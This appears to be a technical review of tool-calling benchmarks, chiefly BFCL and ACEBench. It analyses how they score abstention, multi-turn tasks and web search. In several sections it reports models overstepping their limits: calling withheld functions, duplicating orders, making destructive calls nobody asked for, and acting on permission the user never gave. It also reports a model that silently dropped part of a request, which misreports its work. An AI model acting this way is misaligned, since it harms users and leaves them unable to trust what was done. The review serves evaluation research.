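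BFCL can't deduct a point on the turn where a model should abstain, so these losses aren't direct evidence of a failure to abstain. Liu and Han looked at the conversations in which a model correctly held back and still failed. In half of them, the model made a mistake in its calls on a later turn. In 28%, it had already failed before anything was withheld. In another 18%, it wrote something on a later turn but made no call, often because it restated what it needed or declined again. The extra turn also gives every model one more chance to lose track of the conversation.

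Models often pass even when they guess. GPT-5.4 had tried to change something on the withheld turn in 16.4% of the withheld items it passed. For gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, the share was 45.1%.

### Whether the splits reward asking

Every withheld conversation has a complete twin in the base split, so the same request appears once with everything the model needs and once without. Liu and Han used this to build a direct measure. They kept 223 pairs in which the requested action would change something, such as placing an order or moving a file, and recorded whether the model attempted any such change on that turn. Looking things up didn't count as an attempt. Their measure is

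decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete requests on which the model acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back).

A model that always acts scores 50%, and so does one that never acts. This closes the loophole in the irrelevance tasks.

| Model | BFCL score on the withheld items | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
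| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| gemma-4-E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 ranks sixth of seven models by BFCL's score and first by decision accuracy. The change in rank exaggerates the difference, because six of the seven models lie between 75.8% and 80.7% with overlapping margins of error, and each model ran only once per item. A clearer difference is that GPT-5.4 is the most cautious model when information is missing, but it also hesitates on one complete request in six.

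Liu and Han's prompt experiment is stronger evidence, because it changes one thing and measures both scores. They added a short instruction telling GPT-5.4 to act and not ask questions. The model then acted on 97.8% of complete requests, up from 83.4%, but held back on only 65.9% of incomplete ones, down from 78.0%. Its decision accuracy barely changed (up 1.1 points, within the margin of error), but its BFCL score rose by 13.5 points on the missing-parameter split, 16 on the missing-function split and 23.5 on the base twins.

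The opposite instruction, to ask before guessing, raised gemma-4-31B's decision accuracy by 4.5 points. The model's BFCL score stayed flat on missing parameters and fell on the other three splits, though the fall on missing functions was borderline.

Part of GPT-5.4's gain on BFCL is a real improvement rather than recklessness. In about 55% of the 83 conversations it newly passed, the original run had asked its question and received the answer but stopped responding on a later turn, while the new run carried on to the end. Still, a developer who tunes a model against this score has a reason to discourage questions and none to encourage them.

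The splits also contain some faulty items. Liu and Han checked 231 candidate pairs by hand and removed 8 in which acting on the "incomplete" request was correct. In one, the incomplete message was identical to the complete one, and in others the user had stated the value earlier in the conversation. Another 27 requests also asked for something the model could do without the missing piece.

Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a cruder method. They sort each reply into a call, a question, a refusal or a request for confirmation, and record whether the expected kind of reply appears anywhere in the conversation. xLAM-2-70b, the top scorer among the open models they tested, passes 74.5% of missing-parameter conversations but asks a question in only 8.5%. Gemini 3 Pro passes 39.5% and asks a question in 85.0%.

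Their figures probably understate how often models ask for missing information. Each reply gets only one label, and refusal takes priority over a question, so "I can't place this without a symbol, which one?" may count as a refusal. This might partly explain why GPT-5.4 asks in only 44.0% of missing-parameter conversations by their count, although it refrains from calling far more often by Liu and Han's.

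### Calling a function that isn't there

In the missing-function split, a withheld function still works if the model calls it. Zhao and colleagues describe a trading conversation in which the function for placing orders is missing from the list of available functions. xLAM-2-8b calls it anyway, with the right arguments, and the simulator accepts the order. When the function is back on the list in the next turn, the model places the order again, and the duplicate corrupts the account.

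In 92.3% of the 78 xLAM conversations audited because the model never refused, the model called the withheld function. In Liu and Han's tests of seven models outside the xLAM family, only 5 of 343 attempts to change something used the withheld function's name. The rest used functions that were still available.

Some of those attempts were sensible workarounds. A model without a function for moving files can copy the file, check the copy and delete the original. Between 14% and 24% of the attempts that Liu and Han could replay ended in exactly the state the user wanted. Whether a workaround earns credit depends on the scoring rule. BFCL ignores the turn. Liu and Han count the workaround as an error under their strict rule and accept it under their more lenient one. *UniACE* (2026), a framework that rescores agent benchmarks, has a language model judge the turn, with instructions to accept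 a plain statement of the limit, a valid workaround, a polite refusal or partial completion with an explanation.

Under its instructions, the judge also fails a reply that silently drops the impossible part of a request. Zhao and colleagues found Qwen3-8B doing this in a car-control task. The user asked for fuel and an engine start while the refuelling function was missing, and the model started the engine without mentioning the fuel. This may be the worst reply for a driver, and BFCL cannot mark it down on that turn.

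### A user who answers

Kovalenko and Redchych tested how much BFCL's scripted user lowers the scores of models that ask questions. They kept BFCL's conversations but added a simple rule-based user who replies when the model asks about a consequential action. Models that ask recovered up to four points, and the others recovered none. Most of the gain came from clarifying questions, so the lack of replies in the original script lowers scores for models that ask, but only a little.

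They also looked at whether models ask permission before an action that deletes something, contacts someone or moves money, even when they have every detail they need. In the base split, 322 of the 734 reference turns include such an action, and none includes a request for permission first. Asking for permission earns no credit in any turn of the four splits. Even with a user who answers, no model completed the task and confirmed every such action in more than 6 of the 712 conversations that need one. A high BFCL multi-turn score is therefore no evidence that a model will check before doing something it can't undo.

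### ACEBench's Special type

ACEBench scores abstention directly by giving a model the point for a Special item only if it names the problem. Chen and colleagues built the Exceed items by removing the correct function from the candidates. For Lose and Error items, they had a language model write a dialogue in which the assistant notices the fault, and they kept the user's opening request and the assistant's diagnosis.

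The model's instructions differ from those for Normal items. They describe the three kinds of fault and prescribe a sentence for each. For a Lose item, the model must name the missing parameters and the function. For an Error item, it must give the bad value and its parameter. For an Exceed item, it must use one fixed sentence saying that the functions can't solve the problem. This is more demanding than BFCL's irrelevance tasks, because the model gets no credit for just making no call and has to give a specific diagnosis.

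Every Special item in ACEBench contains a fault, so a model that reports a fault in every request loses no Special points for doing so. A model that answered every Special item with the fixed Exceed sentence would get about a third of the points.

In the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, models fine-tuned on function calling show a steep drop in the combined Chinese and English results.

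| Model | Lose | Error | Exceed | Special overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 94% | 99% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 72% | 96% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 26% | 36% | 79% | 47% |
| Hammer2.1-7b (tool-tuned) | 3% | 18% | 23% | 15% |
| Watt-Tool-8B (tool-tuned) | 7% | 1% | 10% | 6% |
| xLAM-7b-r (tool-tuned) | 1% | 3% | 4% | 3% |

All three tool-tuned models scored lower than they would have by repeating the same sentence every time. Watt-Tool-8B otherwise calls functions competently, scoring 76% on the Normal type. GPT-4o and Claude also score lowest when details are missing.

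Some of the details that ACEBench counts as missing are debatable. In one Lose item, a user who is thinking of moving a business to the Middle East wants a list of major cities. The function requires a `sort` parameter, either ascending or descending, and its description states that it sorts by overall score by default. The expected answer is that `sort` is missing. A good assistant would probably pick an order and show the list, since the choice does no harm and the user can change it. This item tests close reading of the schema more than good sense.

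### What "error blindness" covers

Chen and colleagues divide the failures into two kinds. In "vague error reporting", the model notices a problem but names it imprecisely, for example by calling the missing parameter "sort by" instead of "sort". "Error blindness" covers all other failures, including nearly all those of the tool-tuned models.

| Model | Error blindness | Vague reporting |
|---|---|---|
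| xLAM-7b-r | 195 | 1 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 188 | 4 |
| Hammer2.1-7b | 172 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 145 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (general) | 130 | 36 |

These counts match the accuracy figures only if they cover the 200 Lose and Error items and leave out Exceed. Watt-Tool-8B, for instance, got 8 of those 200 items right, and its 192 failures equal the sum of the 188 and 4 in the table. The error analysis therefore doesn't cover requests that no function fits.

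The name "error blindness" is also misleading, because the category includes failures to report a problem in the required format as well as failures to notice it. A model that replied "Which city are you leaving from?" could count as blind even though it had noticed the missing parameter. Chen and colleagues later renamed the category "Error Detection" but kept the format requirement.

### Why tool-tuned models fail Special but can pass irrelevance

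Fine-tuning for function calling often does no harm on BFCL's irrelevance tasks. ToolACE-2-8B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, had the best irrelevance score among the leading models in the June 2025 table, and LoopTool-8B scored 87.7%, compared with about 79% for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. On ACEBench's Special type, however, Chen and colleagues found that the scores of tool-tuned models fell sharply. They argue that training on a narrow task weakened the models' general ability to follow instructions. Alternatively, the models may still detect that something is wrong but not report it in the wording ACEBench prescribes.

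The training data gives the alternative some support. *Hammer* (2024), which describes the first generation of the Hammer models, reports that fine-tuning on function selection improved calling but weakened irrelevance detection. To counter this, it added 7,500 training examples in which the correct function was removed and the right answer was an empty list. An empty list passes a BFCL irrelevance item but fails an Exceed item, which requires a sentence.

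Results by language suggest the same thing. Hammer2.1-7b scored 3% on the English Special items and 26% on the Chinese ones. A model that couldn't recognise a faulty request should do about equally badly in both languages. The model may have learned an output habit from English training examples that is weaker in Chinese, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The required wording can't fully explain the low scores, though. Zhao and colleagues ran two of the same models on BFCL's withheld splits, which accept any recognisable question instead of requiring a fixed sentence. Watt-Tool-8B asked a question in 7.0% of missing-parameter conversations, and Hammer2.1-7b in 0.5%. On ACEBench's Lose items they scored 7% and 3%. Freedom of wording made no visible difference, so when a detail is missing, these models do fill it in themselves instead of asking. The evidence is more mixed for requests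 that no function fits, because Zhao and colleagues' count of refusals would miss an empty list, just as ACEBench's scorer does.

The two explanations also overlap. The Special instructions spell out what to write, so a model that spots the fault but answers with an empty list has failed to follow instructions, as Chen and colleagues claim, but it hasn't shown that it was blind to the fault. They don't report how many of the "blind" replies were invented calls, empty lists or ordinary questions, and that breakdown would settle most of the matter.

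The size of the loss also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Watt-Tool-8B started from Llama-3.1-8B, which scores only 21% on Special, and Hammer2.1-7b started from a coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 22%. Watt-Tool-8B lost about 15 points relative to its starting model and Hammer2.1-7b about 8, much less than a comparison with the general Qwen2.5-7B suggests.

Fine-tuning for tool use does not always cause a model to lose the ability to abstain. In the November 2025 revision of the ACEBench paper, LoopTool-8B scores 80.7% on the English Special items, while Watt-Tool-8B scores 2.0%, though both are tuned for tool use. The ability to abstain seems to depend on whether a model's training included requests it should turn down, and in what form.

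Even the same model asks questions more often in some settings than in others. xLAM-2-8b asks a question in 19.5% of BFCL's missing-parameter conversations. Zhao and colleagues also ran it on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with a live simulated user, and selected 36 tasks in which the user withholds information until asked. It asked at least one question in every one of these tasks but completed very few of them.

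## Finishing a task over several turns

A model that asks for a missing detail still has to finish the task once it gets the answer. Both benchmarks test this by running the model's calls in a simulated service and comparing the service's final state with the correct one. A pass appears to be direct evidence that the model finished the task, and the strength of that evidence depends on how realistic the service and the user are and which ways of completing the task the scorer accepts.

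### How BFCL runs a conversation

BFCL V3 has 800 multi-turn tasks, made up of 200 base conversations and three altered versions of each. Patil and colleagues call the setting "stateful", meaning that each call can change the system that later calls work on. Kovalenko and Redchych, who read the code of the March 2026 release, count eight simulated services with 128 functions in total: a file system, a messaging app, a social network, a ticket system, a trading account, a travel agency, a car and a calculator. A base conversation has three or four user messages on average, and the reference solution makes about six calls.

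A script supplies the user's messages. After each one, the model can make any number of calls, up to a step limit, and receives their results. When it replies without a call, BFCL sends the next message. In one base conversation, the user is organising some reports.

| User's message | Reference calls | Does the visible state change? |
|---|---|---|
| Move the final report into a new `temp` folder | `cd`, `mkdir`, `mv` | Yes |
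| Search it for "budget analysis" | `cd`, `grep` | No |
| Sort it by line | `sort` | No |
| Move the previous report there too and compare the two | `cd`, `mv`, `cd`, `diff` | Yes |

BFCL checks a turn by running the reference calls on a second copy of the services. Every public attribute of the model's copy must match the reference copy's, so here the right files must be in the right folders with the right contents. The results the model has received so far must also include every result the reference calls returned, in any order.

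The condition on results matters because the reference only looks things up in about 300 of the 734 base turns. In those turns, comparing states can show only that the model made no unwanted changes. The model passes the search turn if it got back the same matching lines as the reference did.

A conversation passes only if every turn does, so a small error rate per turn can add up to a much larger failure rate for whole conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 71.5% of the base conversations in Kovalenko and Redchych's tests. If turns succeeded or failed independently, that would mean it passed about 91% of individual turns.

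### Valid routes that BFCL rejects

This check is lenient in some ways. The code contains a test of the order of calls, but BFCL's developers have switched it off. Extra calls are not penalized, so a model can also list a folder before moving a file, or try a function that fails and then use another.

But the condition on results makes this stricter than a check of the end state alone. If a model moves the final report by copying it into `temp` and deleting the original, the files end up in the same places, but the turn fails because the model never receives the message that the move function returns. A model that displays the whole report and points out the budget passage has met the user's request, but it also fails because it didn't run the search. Even comparing the two reports in the opposite order probably fails, since the differences come back with the two sides swapped.

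Reading transcripts is the surest way to find out how often a benchmark rejects a valid route. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts disputed 40 of 200 BFCL V4 verdicts. Those 40 include errors of every kind, so BFCL rejected a valid route in at most 20% of that sample.

The check ignores the file system's current folder because it is a private attribute, so a model can end a turn in the wrong folder without penalty unless a later call exposes the mistake. More importantly, neither condition covers what the model tells the user, even when the user wanted information and the reply is the entire result. A model could run the comparison, get the right output and describe it wrongly, and the turn would still pass.

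### Base and long-context scores

The long-context split pads the same conversations with a very long context. Kovalenko and Redchych's results show how unevenly this affects models.

| Model | Base | Long context | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8b | 77.0% | 67.0% | 10.0 |
| xLAM-2-3b | 72.5% | 45.0% | 27.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 66.0% | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 |
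| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 31.5% | 20.5 |

The two xLAM models score almost the same on the base split but 22 points apart with a long context, so a base score is a poor guide to how well a model performs in a cluttered workspace.

Some of the open models' losses come from how they were run. Kovalenko and Redchych gave these models a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of at most 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Depending on the model, between 1 and 62 of the 200 long-context conversations exceeded this limit and counted as failures. For the worst-affected model, this could account for up to 31 points. The same model might score higher on hardware that allows a larger window, if it supports one.

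### ACEBench's Agent tasks

ACEBench's Agent tasks also run in simulated services, such as a phone. Chen and colleagues programmed each service's functions, such as logging in, calculating a price and taking payment, and wrote rules for how the assistant should behave. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a paper on improving open models as agents, reports that 30 of the 50 tasks are multi-turn and 20 are multi-step. The simulated user replies throughout the multi-turn tasks but sends only one message in the multi-step tasks, after which the model works alone.

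Under its rules, the phone assistant must know both the sender and the recipient before sending a text message. If the memory is full, it must ask the user which message to delete. After showing a message, it must offer to add a reminder or write a reply. It ends the task by writing "finish conversation". To follow such rules, the assistant has to ask questions that BFCL's scripted user could not answer.

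ACEBench gives each task two scores:

- **End accuracy** is 1 if every attribute of the services matches the target state, and 0 otherwise.
- **Process accuracy** is n/m, where m is the number of calls in an ideal sequence and n is the number of those that the model's own sequence matches.

A transcript in Saeidi and colleagues' paper shows how the two can differ. The open model Qwen2.5-72B plays both the assistant and the user, who wants to invite Frank to lunch by text.

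1. The assistant tries to send the message, giving the sender's name as "user". The phone refuses because Wi-Fi is off, so the assistant turns it on.
2. The next attempt fails because the inbox is full. The assistant asks which message to delete, and the user chooses the oldest. The assistant looks up its number and deletes it.
3. The next attempt fails because the sender or receiver "does not exist". The assistant asks the user to confirm the recipient's name, and the user confirms that it is Frank.
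4. After more failures, the user offers Frank's phone number and then his email address. The assistant tries both and never gets the message through.

The recipient was fine all along. The sender's name should have been Grace, and the assistant had not asked for it.

Suppose the ideal sequence has four calls: turn on Wi-Fi, find the oldest message, delete it, and send the invitation from Grace to Frank. The assistant matched three of them, so its process accuracy is 75%, but its end accuracy is 0. The process score is a fair measure of how far the assistant got, but the result is worse for Grace, who has lost an old message and still hasn't invited Frank.

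A model can also score higher on end accuracy than on process accuracy. It might find the oldest message by reading through the inbox, then delete it and send the invitation correctly. Its end accuracy would be 1, but its process accuracy would be only 75% because it skipped the dedicated lookup function. In this case, the model loses points for a valid alternative to the fixed path. The published formula also doesn't specify how to score a harmless extra call near the start, which would break every later match if the scorer compared the model's calls with the fixed path position by position.

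This does little harm to ACEBench's main ranking. The ranking's Agent figures match the average of the two end accuracies, so they seem to exclude process accuracy. Process accuracy works better as a diagnostic for developers than as a measure of success.

Neither score measures whether the assistant followed the rules about asking. If it had deleted the oldest message without asking Grace, the final state and the calls would have been the same as if it had asked properly. A model that breaks the rule and guesses correctly gets full marks, as on BFCL's withheld turns.

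### Agent scores

The first results, from early 2025, are now mostly of historical interest. Each cell gives end accuracy, then process accuracy.

| Model | Multi-turn | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50% / 66% | 85% / 96% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 32% / 55% | 38% / 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% / 42% | 58% / 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% / 28% | 13% / 16% |
| Hammer2.1-7b | 9% / 34% | 25% / 43% |

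GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when the user spoke only once. Those tasks differ from the ones with longer conversations, so conversation length may not be the only reason. Chen and colleagues attribute the Agent errors to wrong calls, broken rules and lost information. The last two become more likely as the user keeps adding things to remember.

Saeidi and colleagues later ran the 30 multi-turn tasks on four open models from the Qwen family. They compared ACEBench's own agent set-up with ReAct, a common method that alternates between written reasoning and actions, and with their own framework, FAMA. FAMA analyses how a model fails and adds helper agents to address those failures. For ACEBench, it usually added a planner, which lists the steps in advance, and a verifier, which comments on each action.

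| Model | ACEBench's own agent | ReAct | ReAct with FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.0% / 41.6% | 10.0% / 51.3% | 20.0% / 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.7% / 40.8% | 20.0% / 61.3% | 23.3% / 58.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% / 46.5% | 13.3% / 50.2% | 30.0% / 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.3% / 45.1% | 36.7% / 57.6% | 43.3% / 65.2% |

None of these models is among the strongest of 2026, so the table doesn't mean that the tasks are still hard for the best ones. The table also shows how process accuracy can mislead a developer. Switching Qwen3-32B to ReAct raised its process accuracy from 46.5% to 50.2% but cut its end accuracy from 23.3% to 13.3%, or from 7 completed tasks to 4. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance.

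Adding FAMA's helpers to ACEBench's own agent for Qwen2.5-72B produced the largest improvement, raising end accuracy from 23.3% to 50.0%. The model itself was unchanged, so an Agent score measures a model together with the software around it. Some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks, because FAMA picks its helpers based on the model's failures on the same tasks it then reruns.

The two tables also aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o played the user in the original benchmark, while Saeidi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B.

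### Scripted and simulated users

A script takes little compute to run and gives every model the same messages, but it doesn't make scores repeatable, because the model's own behaviour varies. Kovalenko and Redchych found that 22 to 147 of the 800 verdicts changed between two runs of the same open model, under conditions that turned out to make no difference.

The main drawback is that the scripted user can't adapt. If a model fails to move the report, the user still asks it to search the file in its new place. Real users are also often vaguer than BFCL's, who tend to state every value the model needs, as Kovalenko and Redchych point out, so the model seldom has to work out what they want.

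Leaving their questions unanswered seems to lower current models' scores only a little. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored roughly four points higher with Kovalenko and Redchych's rule-based user, but only about half of that gain came from the 101 conversations in which the user answered something. The rest was within the normal variation between runs. The drop could be much larger for a model whose developers had trained it to check with people.

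Simulating the user's replies introduces errors, even when the replies follow simple rules. In a trial run by Kovalenko and Redchych, the simulated user sometimes said yes to an offer made after the work was done, and Qwen3-8B treated this as permission for things the user had not requested. As a result, three conversations reached the step limit. In the final version, the simulated user still approves an action if the model names the right function but the wrong file or recipient.

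A language model playing the user can respond to more than fixed rules can, but it may also invent things. In the transcript about Frank, the phone number 123-456-7890 and the address frank@example.com look made up, and they misled the assistant further. The user was not the main cause of the failure, though. In a second run of the same task, with FAMA's helpers, the assistant asked for the names of both the sender and the receiver, the user replied that the sender was Grace, and the message went through.

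There is some evidence that simulated users usually keep to their instructions. *VitaBench* (2025), another benchmark for agents, had two annotators check 100 conversations with its own simulated user, which scored 9.48 out of 10 for fidelity. When the agent asked for a detail that wasn't in the instructions, this user said "I don't know" instead of making something up. The paper treats the remaining deviations, such as "prefer non-spicy food" in place of "cannot eat spicy", as natural variation. That seems too generous, because an agent that can't find a mild dish could reasonably order a spicy one for someone who prefers non-spicy food, but not for someone who can't eat spicy food.

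An average fidelity score also doesn't show how many tasks a bad reply ruined. ACEBench has only 30 multi-turn tasks, so one such reply can lower a model's score on them by 3.3 points.

The simulated user is still better for predicting how an agent will deal with real people, because it at least lets the model ask questions and use the answers. When comparing two versions of one model, a script is better, because a stray remark by the simulated user could hide a small difference between them.

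### How faithful the simulated services are

An end-state check can detect only the effects that the programmers built into the service. In BFCL's trading account, placing an order doesn't reduce the balance. A careful model that checked the balance after buying shares would find it unchanged, and might treat the order as failed and place it again. The duplicate order would fail the state comparison. Contacting customer support in the travel service doesn't change the state, so the check can't detect a model doing it unprompted. One of the car's weather functions is designed to always return an error.

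ACEBench's simulated phone makes some things easier than a real one would. When the inbox is full, the error message tells the assistant to ask the user which message to delete, whereas most software only reports the problem. The error saying that a sender or receiver "does not exist" is more realistic, because the assistant has to work out which of the two is wrong. Qwen2.5-72B went wrong at this step.

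Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, argue that fully programmed services like these take a lot of work to build and revise. They propose having a language model simulate the service while still comparing final states. This could provide the wider range of services needed to test agentic generalisation. But a simulated service, like a simulated user, could make mistakes, and those mistakes would directly affect the final state used for scoring.

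### Scoring the steps as well as the outcome

A model can reach the right state in a way nobody would want, such as by deleting a file and recreating it. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore replay recorded BFCL runs call by call and look for destructive calls that the reference doesn't make. They count a function as destructive if it deletes or overwrites data, reaches other people, moves money or acts on the physical world, and 24 of the 128 functions qualify. Under their stricter score, a conversation succeeds only if it passes BFCL's check, contains no extra destructive call and doesn't repeat a write, such as posting the same message twice.

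| Model | BFCL base score | Stricter score | Extra destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8b | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3b | 72.5% | 68.5% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |

Under the stricter test, xLAM-2-8b fails nearly a fifth of the conversations it had passed and falls behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. The ranking of the 11 open models in the study hardly changes, though (the rank correlation is 0.98). Someone could use either score to compare open models, but should look at the stricter one when deciding whether to give a model access to real accounts.

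Which functions count as destructive is partly a matter of opinion. Two people and two language models labelled the functions and disagreed about several, including whether overwriting a file counts as deletion. Haiku's count over all four splits ranges from 70 to 201, depending on whose labels are used. The choice of labels barely affects the largest drop in the table, which stays between 14.0 and 14.5 points.

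The stricter score still relies on the reference, so it can penalise a model that takes a different but reasonable route involving a destructive call. It rightly doesn't penalise extra lookups. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 459 more lookups than the reference on the base split, and none of them repeated an earlier lookup when nothing had changed in between. Those calls take time and money, but many of them may be a model checking before it acts.

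In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) don't use a reference path. Instead, they check whether each call could run at the point where it is made: the function must be available, the arguments must fit the schema, the system must be in a suitable state, and any value the call refers to must exist. Any sequence of valid calls gets full credit, whatever its order. They ran this test on 200 BFCL V3 tasks, 50 from each split, using GPT-5.4 in four setups.

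| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Runs without an invalid call |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61% | 69% |
| Makes a plan, but need not follow it | 78% | 78% |
| Follows an unchecked plan | 94% | 47% |
| Follows a plan that a verifier has checked | 94% | 94% |

By outcome alone, the last two arrangements are tied. Yet one of them made at least one invalid call in more than half of its runs and recovered from most of these errors. Rezaeian and colleagues split the completion rate into two parts:

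completion rate = q × s + (1 − q) × r,

where q is the share of runs without an invalid call, s is the success rate of those runs, and r is the success rate of the others. The extreme case is Llama-4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, following an unchecked plan. Only 10 of its 200 runs had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded as well, so the completion rate was 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.73, or 74%.

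GPT-5.4's 47% is probably due more to the unchecked plan than to the model. With the unchecked plan, about 93 of the 106 runs that included an invalid call still succeeded, while none of the 61 such runs under ReAct did. Because the same model's results differ so much between the two arrangements, it is risky to generalise from either.

Whether an invalid call is a fault also depends on the call. In the successful run of the lunch invitation, the assistant learned about the Wi-Fi, the full inbox and the missing sender from three rejected attempts to send the message. Learning from errors this way is normal when a failed attempt does no harm. With payments, an agent that learns the rules by breaking them is risky, even if it always completes the task eventually. Runs can also fail without any invalid calls, as about 17 of the ReAct runs did.

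The same model's completion rate rose from 61% to 94% when it followed a plan, though a short summary of the system's state that the planner receives may have helped. BFCL normally runs a model in a plain loop without this help, which is how Zhao and colleagues got their figure of 57% for GPT-5.4 on the base split. A middling multi-turn score can therefore underestimate how well a model will do inside a well-built agent.

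## Web search and memory: the agentic tasks of BFCL V4

In the tasks that V4 added in July 2025, the model gets one question and a few general-purpose tools. It chooses what to look up, in what order, and when to stop and answer. In BFCL's multi-turn conversations, by contrast, the user decides what happens next, and every turn has a list of reference calls. The V4 tasks have no such list, and BFCL grades only the final answer.

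These tasks require much more than calling a described function once. The schema of a weather function gives the model nearly all the information it needs, but the schema of a search tool doesn't specify what to search for. *SEAL* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses V4's search and memory tasks as an out-of-distribution test for a model trained on V3, because the tools, the tasks and the pattern of interaction all differ. By EvalScope's count, V4 has 100 search questions, each run under two conditions, and 155 memory questions, each run with three kinds of memory. These runs make up 13% of V4's items but 40% of its overall score.

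### One question, three look-ups

The first search question in a public copy of the data, called *bfcl v4 web search*, opens with a remark about luxury goods, then asks who Forbes ranked in April 2025 as the wealthiest person in the country where the world's most expensive tea comes from. The copy includes notes that break the question into steps.

| Look-up | Answer in the notes |
|---|---|
| What is the most expensive tea in the world? | Da Hong Pao |
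| Which country produces it? | China |
| Who is the richest billionaire in China? | Zhong Shanshan |

The accepted final answer, however, is Zhang Yiming, which differs from the notes but seems to be right. Xu (2025), in *ByteDance Founder Zhang Yiming Ousts Nongfu Spring's Boss as China's Richest Man*, reported on 27 March 2025 that Zhang had overtaken Zhong on the Forbes and Bloomberg rankings. Whoever wrote the notes probably used an older page. The mismatch doesn't affect a model's score, since BFCL doesn't mark the intermediate steps.

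Some mistakes along the way don't affect the answer. A model that settled on a different Chinese tea, for example, would still arrive at China. At the last step, though, the model could wrongly answer Zhong by using a page that is slightly too old, or one of several that are too new. Zhong was back in first place by October 2025, according to City News Service's *Bottled water tycoon tops China's richest list again* (2025), though on the Hurun list rather than the Forbes one. The model therefore has to notice the date in the question and check that its source matches.

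Of the first 90 questions in the copy, 24 need two look-ups, 28 need three and 38 need four. A model that got each look-up right 90% of the time would answer about 72% of these questions correctly if its errors were independent and it never corrected any.

The subject matter is narrow. The last step is typically to find a mayor, a coach, somebody's spouse or the year an institution opened, and 36 of the 90 chains pass through a Guinness World Records page. *SEAL* describes the track as a test of retrieving and synthesising information, but the synthesis mostly consists of using one fact in the next query. The tasks don't include reconciling conflicting reports or writing up the findings.

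### Snippets and errors

The model can search the web and open the pages it finds. In the base version, search results include snippets, the short extracts that search engines show under each link. The other version removes them, so the model gets only titles and links and has to choose a page, open it and find the fact in the full text. The questions are the same in both versions, so the gap between the two scores shows how much a model depends on snippets.

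G-REPA's copy of the V4 announcement mentions error recovery. Live web search tasks can test this without staged faults, because pages fail to load, queries return nothing useful, and a plausible early answer may not lead to the final one. AST matching can't test how a model responds to these problems.

### Marking the answers

Each question has a list of accepted answers, often with variants. One list has three versions of a Korean university president's name, and another accepts both "7" and "seven". For the prime minister of Kuwait, the only accepted answer is "Sheikh", which makes sense only if the checker looks for the accepted text within the model's answer. Such a check is more lenient than BFCL's matching of argument values because the model can phrase its answer freely, but it would also accept an answer that named the wrong sheikh.

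A few keys look faulty:

- One question asks where the chief financial officer of the company behind 2024's best-selling electric car earned a bachelor's degree. The notes say Delhi University, but the only accepted answer is "2003".
- Another asks for the release date of the AI model with the best result on the ARC-AGI benchmark as of January 2025. The notes name OpenAI's o3, then give the release date of its smaller sibling, o3-mini.
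- A third depends on which company in the S&P 500 index had the highest revenue growth in 2024. The source in the notes is about changes in share price.

When the notes and the key disagree, the key may still be right. For the Canadian prime minister's 2024 salary, the notes give 203,100 dollars and the key gives 406,200, which is double. The prime minister receives a member of parliament's salary plus a supplement of the same size, so the key's total is probably correct.

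Only the "2003" entry is plainly the wrong kind of answer, which suggests that bad answer keys lower a strong model's score by a few points at most. The passage of time is probably a bigger problem.

### Answers that go out of date

At least 25 of the 90 questions, including the tea question, specify April 2025. The date keeps the correct answers fixed, but it makes the questions harder as time passes, because search engines tend to return the latest holder of an office or record.

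Other questions ask who currently holds a position without giving a date. One asks for the current mayor of the city where the studio behind 2024's Game of the Year is based (Tokyo). Another asks for the current coach of the cricket team in a tennis player's home city (Bangalore). Once someone new takes the position, the answer key is out of date, and a model that finds the correct answer will be marked wrong.

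Sometimes the date in a question is ambiguous. One question asks how many children "the president of the largest university in the U.S. by acreage in 2024" has. The answer key refers to Sandeep Mazumder of Berry College, but the announcement in the notes dates his new role to 1 July 2025. A model that applied "2024" to the president as well as the acreage would look up someone else and could easily get a different number.

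Questions can also get easier over time. One asks for the birth country of the cyclist who won the 2024 Tour de France. A model whose training data includes that summer's news can probably answer "Slovenia" without searching. The same is true of many questions about 2024 prizes, films and elections. So a newer model can score higher than an older one because it has more of the answers from its training data, even if it is no better at searching. Running the questions with the search tool switched off would show how much of a score comes from memory.

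A public web page with a copy of the data lists the questions next to their accepted answers, so a model that pasted a whole question into its search tool could in principle find the answer. This form of contamination can occur even if the test items are not in the training data, and it becomes more likely as more copies appear. Evaluators can guard against it by blocking known copies or by checking the logs of which pages the model opened.

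### A live search service

BFCL sends its queries through SerpAPI, a commercial service that returns search-engine results to programs. EvalScope warns that without a valid key and enough credit, the search scores may all be zero. Readers of a results table can't tell whether a zero comes from this problem or from the model's failure. Gorilla's instructions also let users replace SerpAPI with another service by editing one function, so two teams can publish scores for "BFCL web search" that come from different search engines, on different dates, with different pages available.

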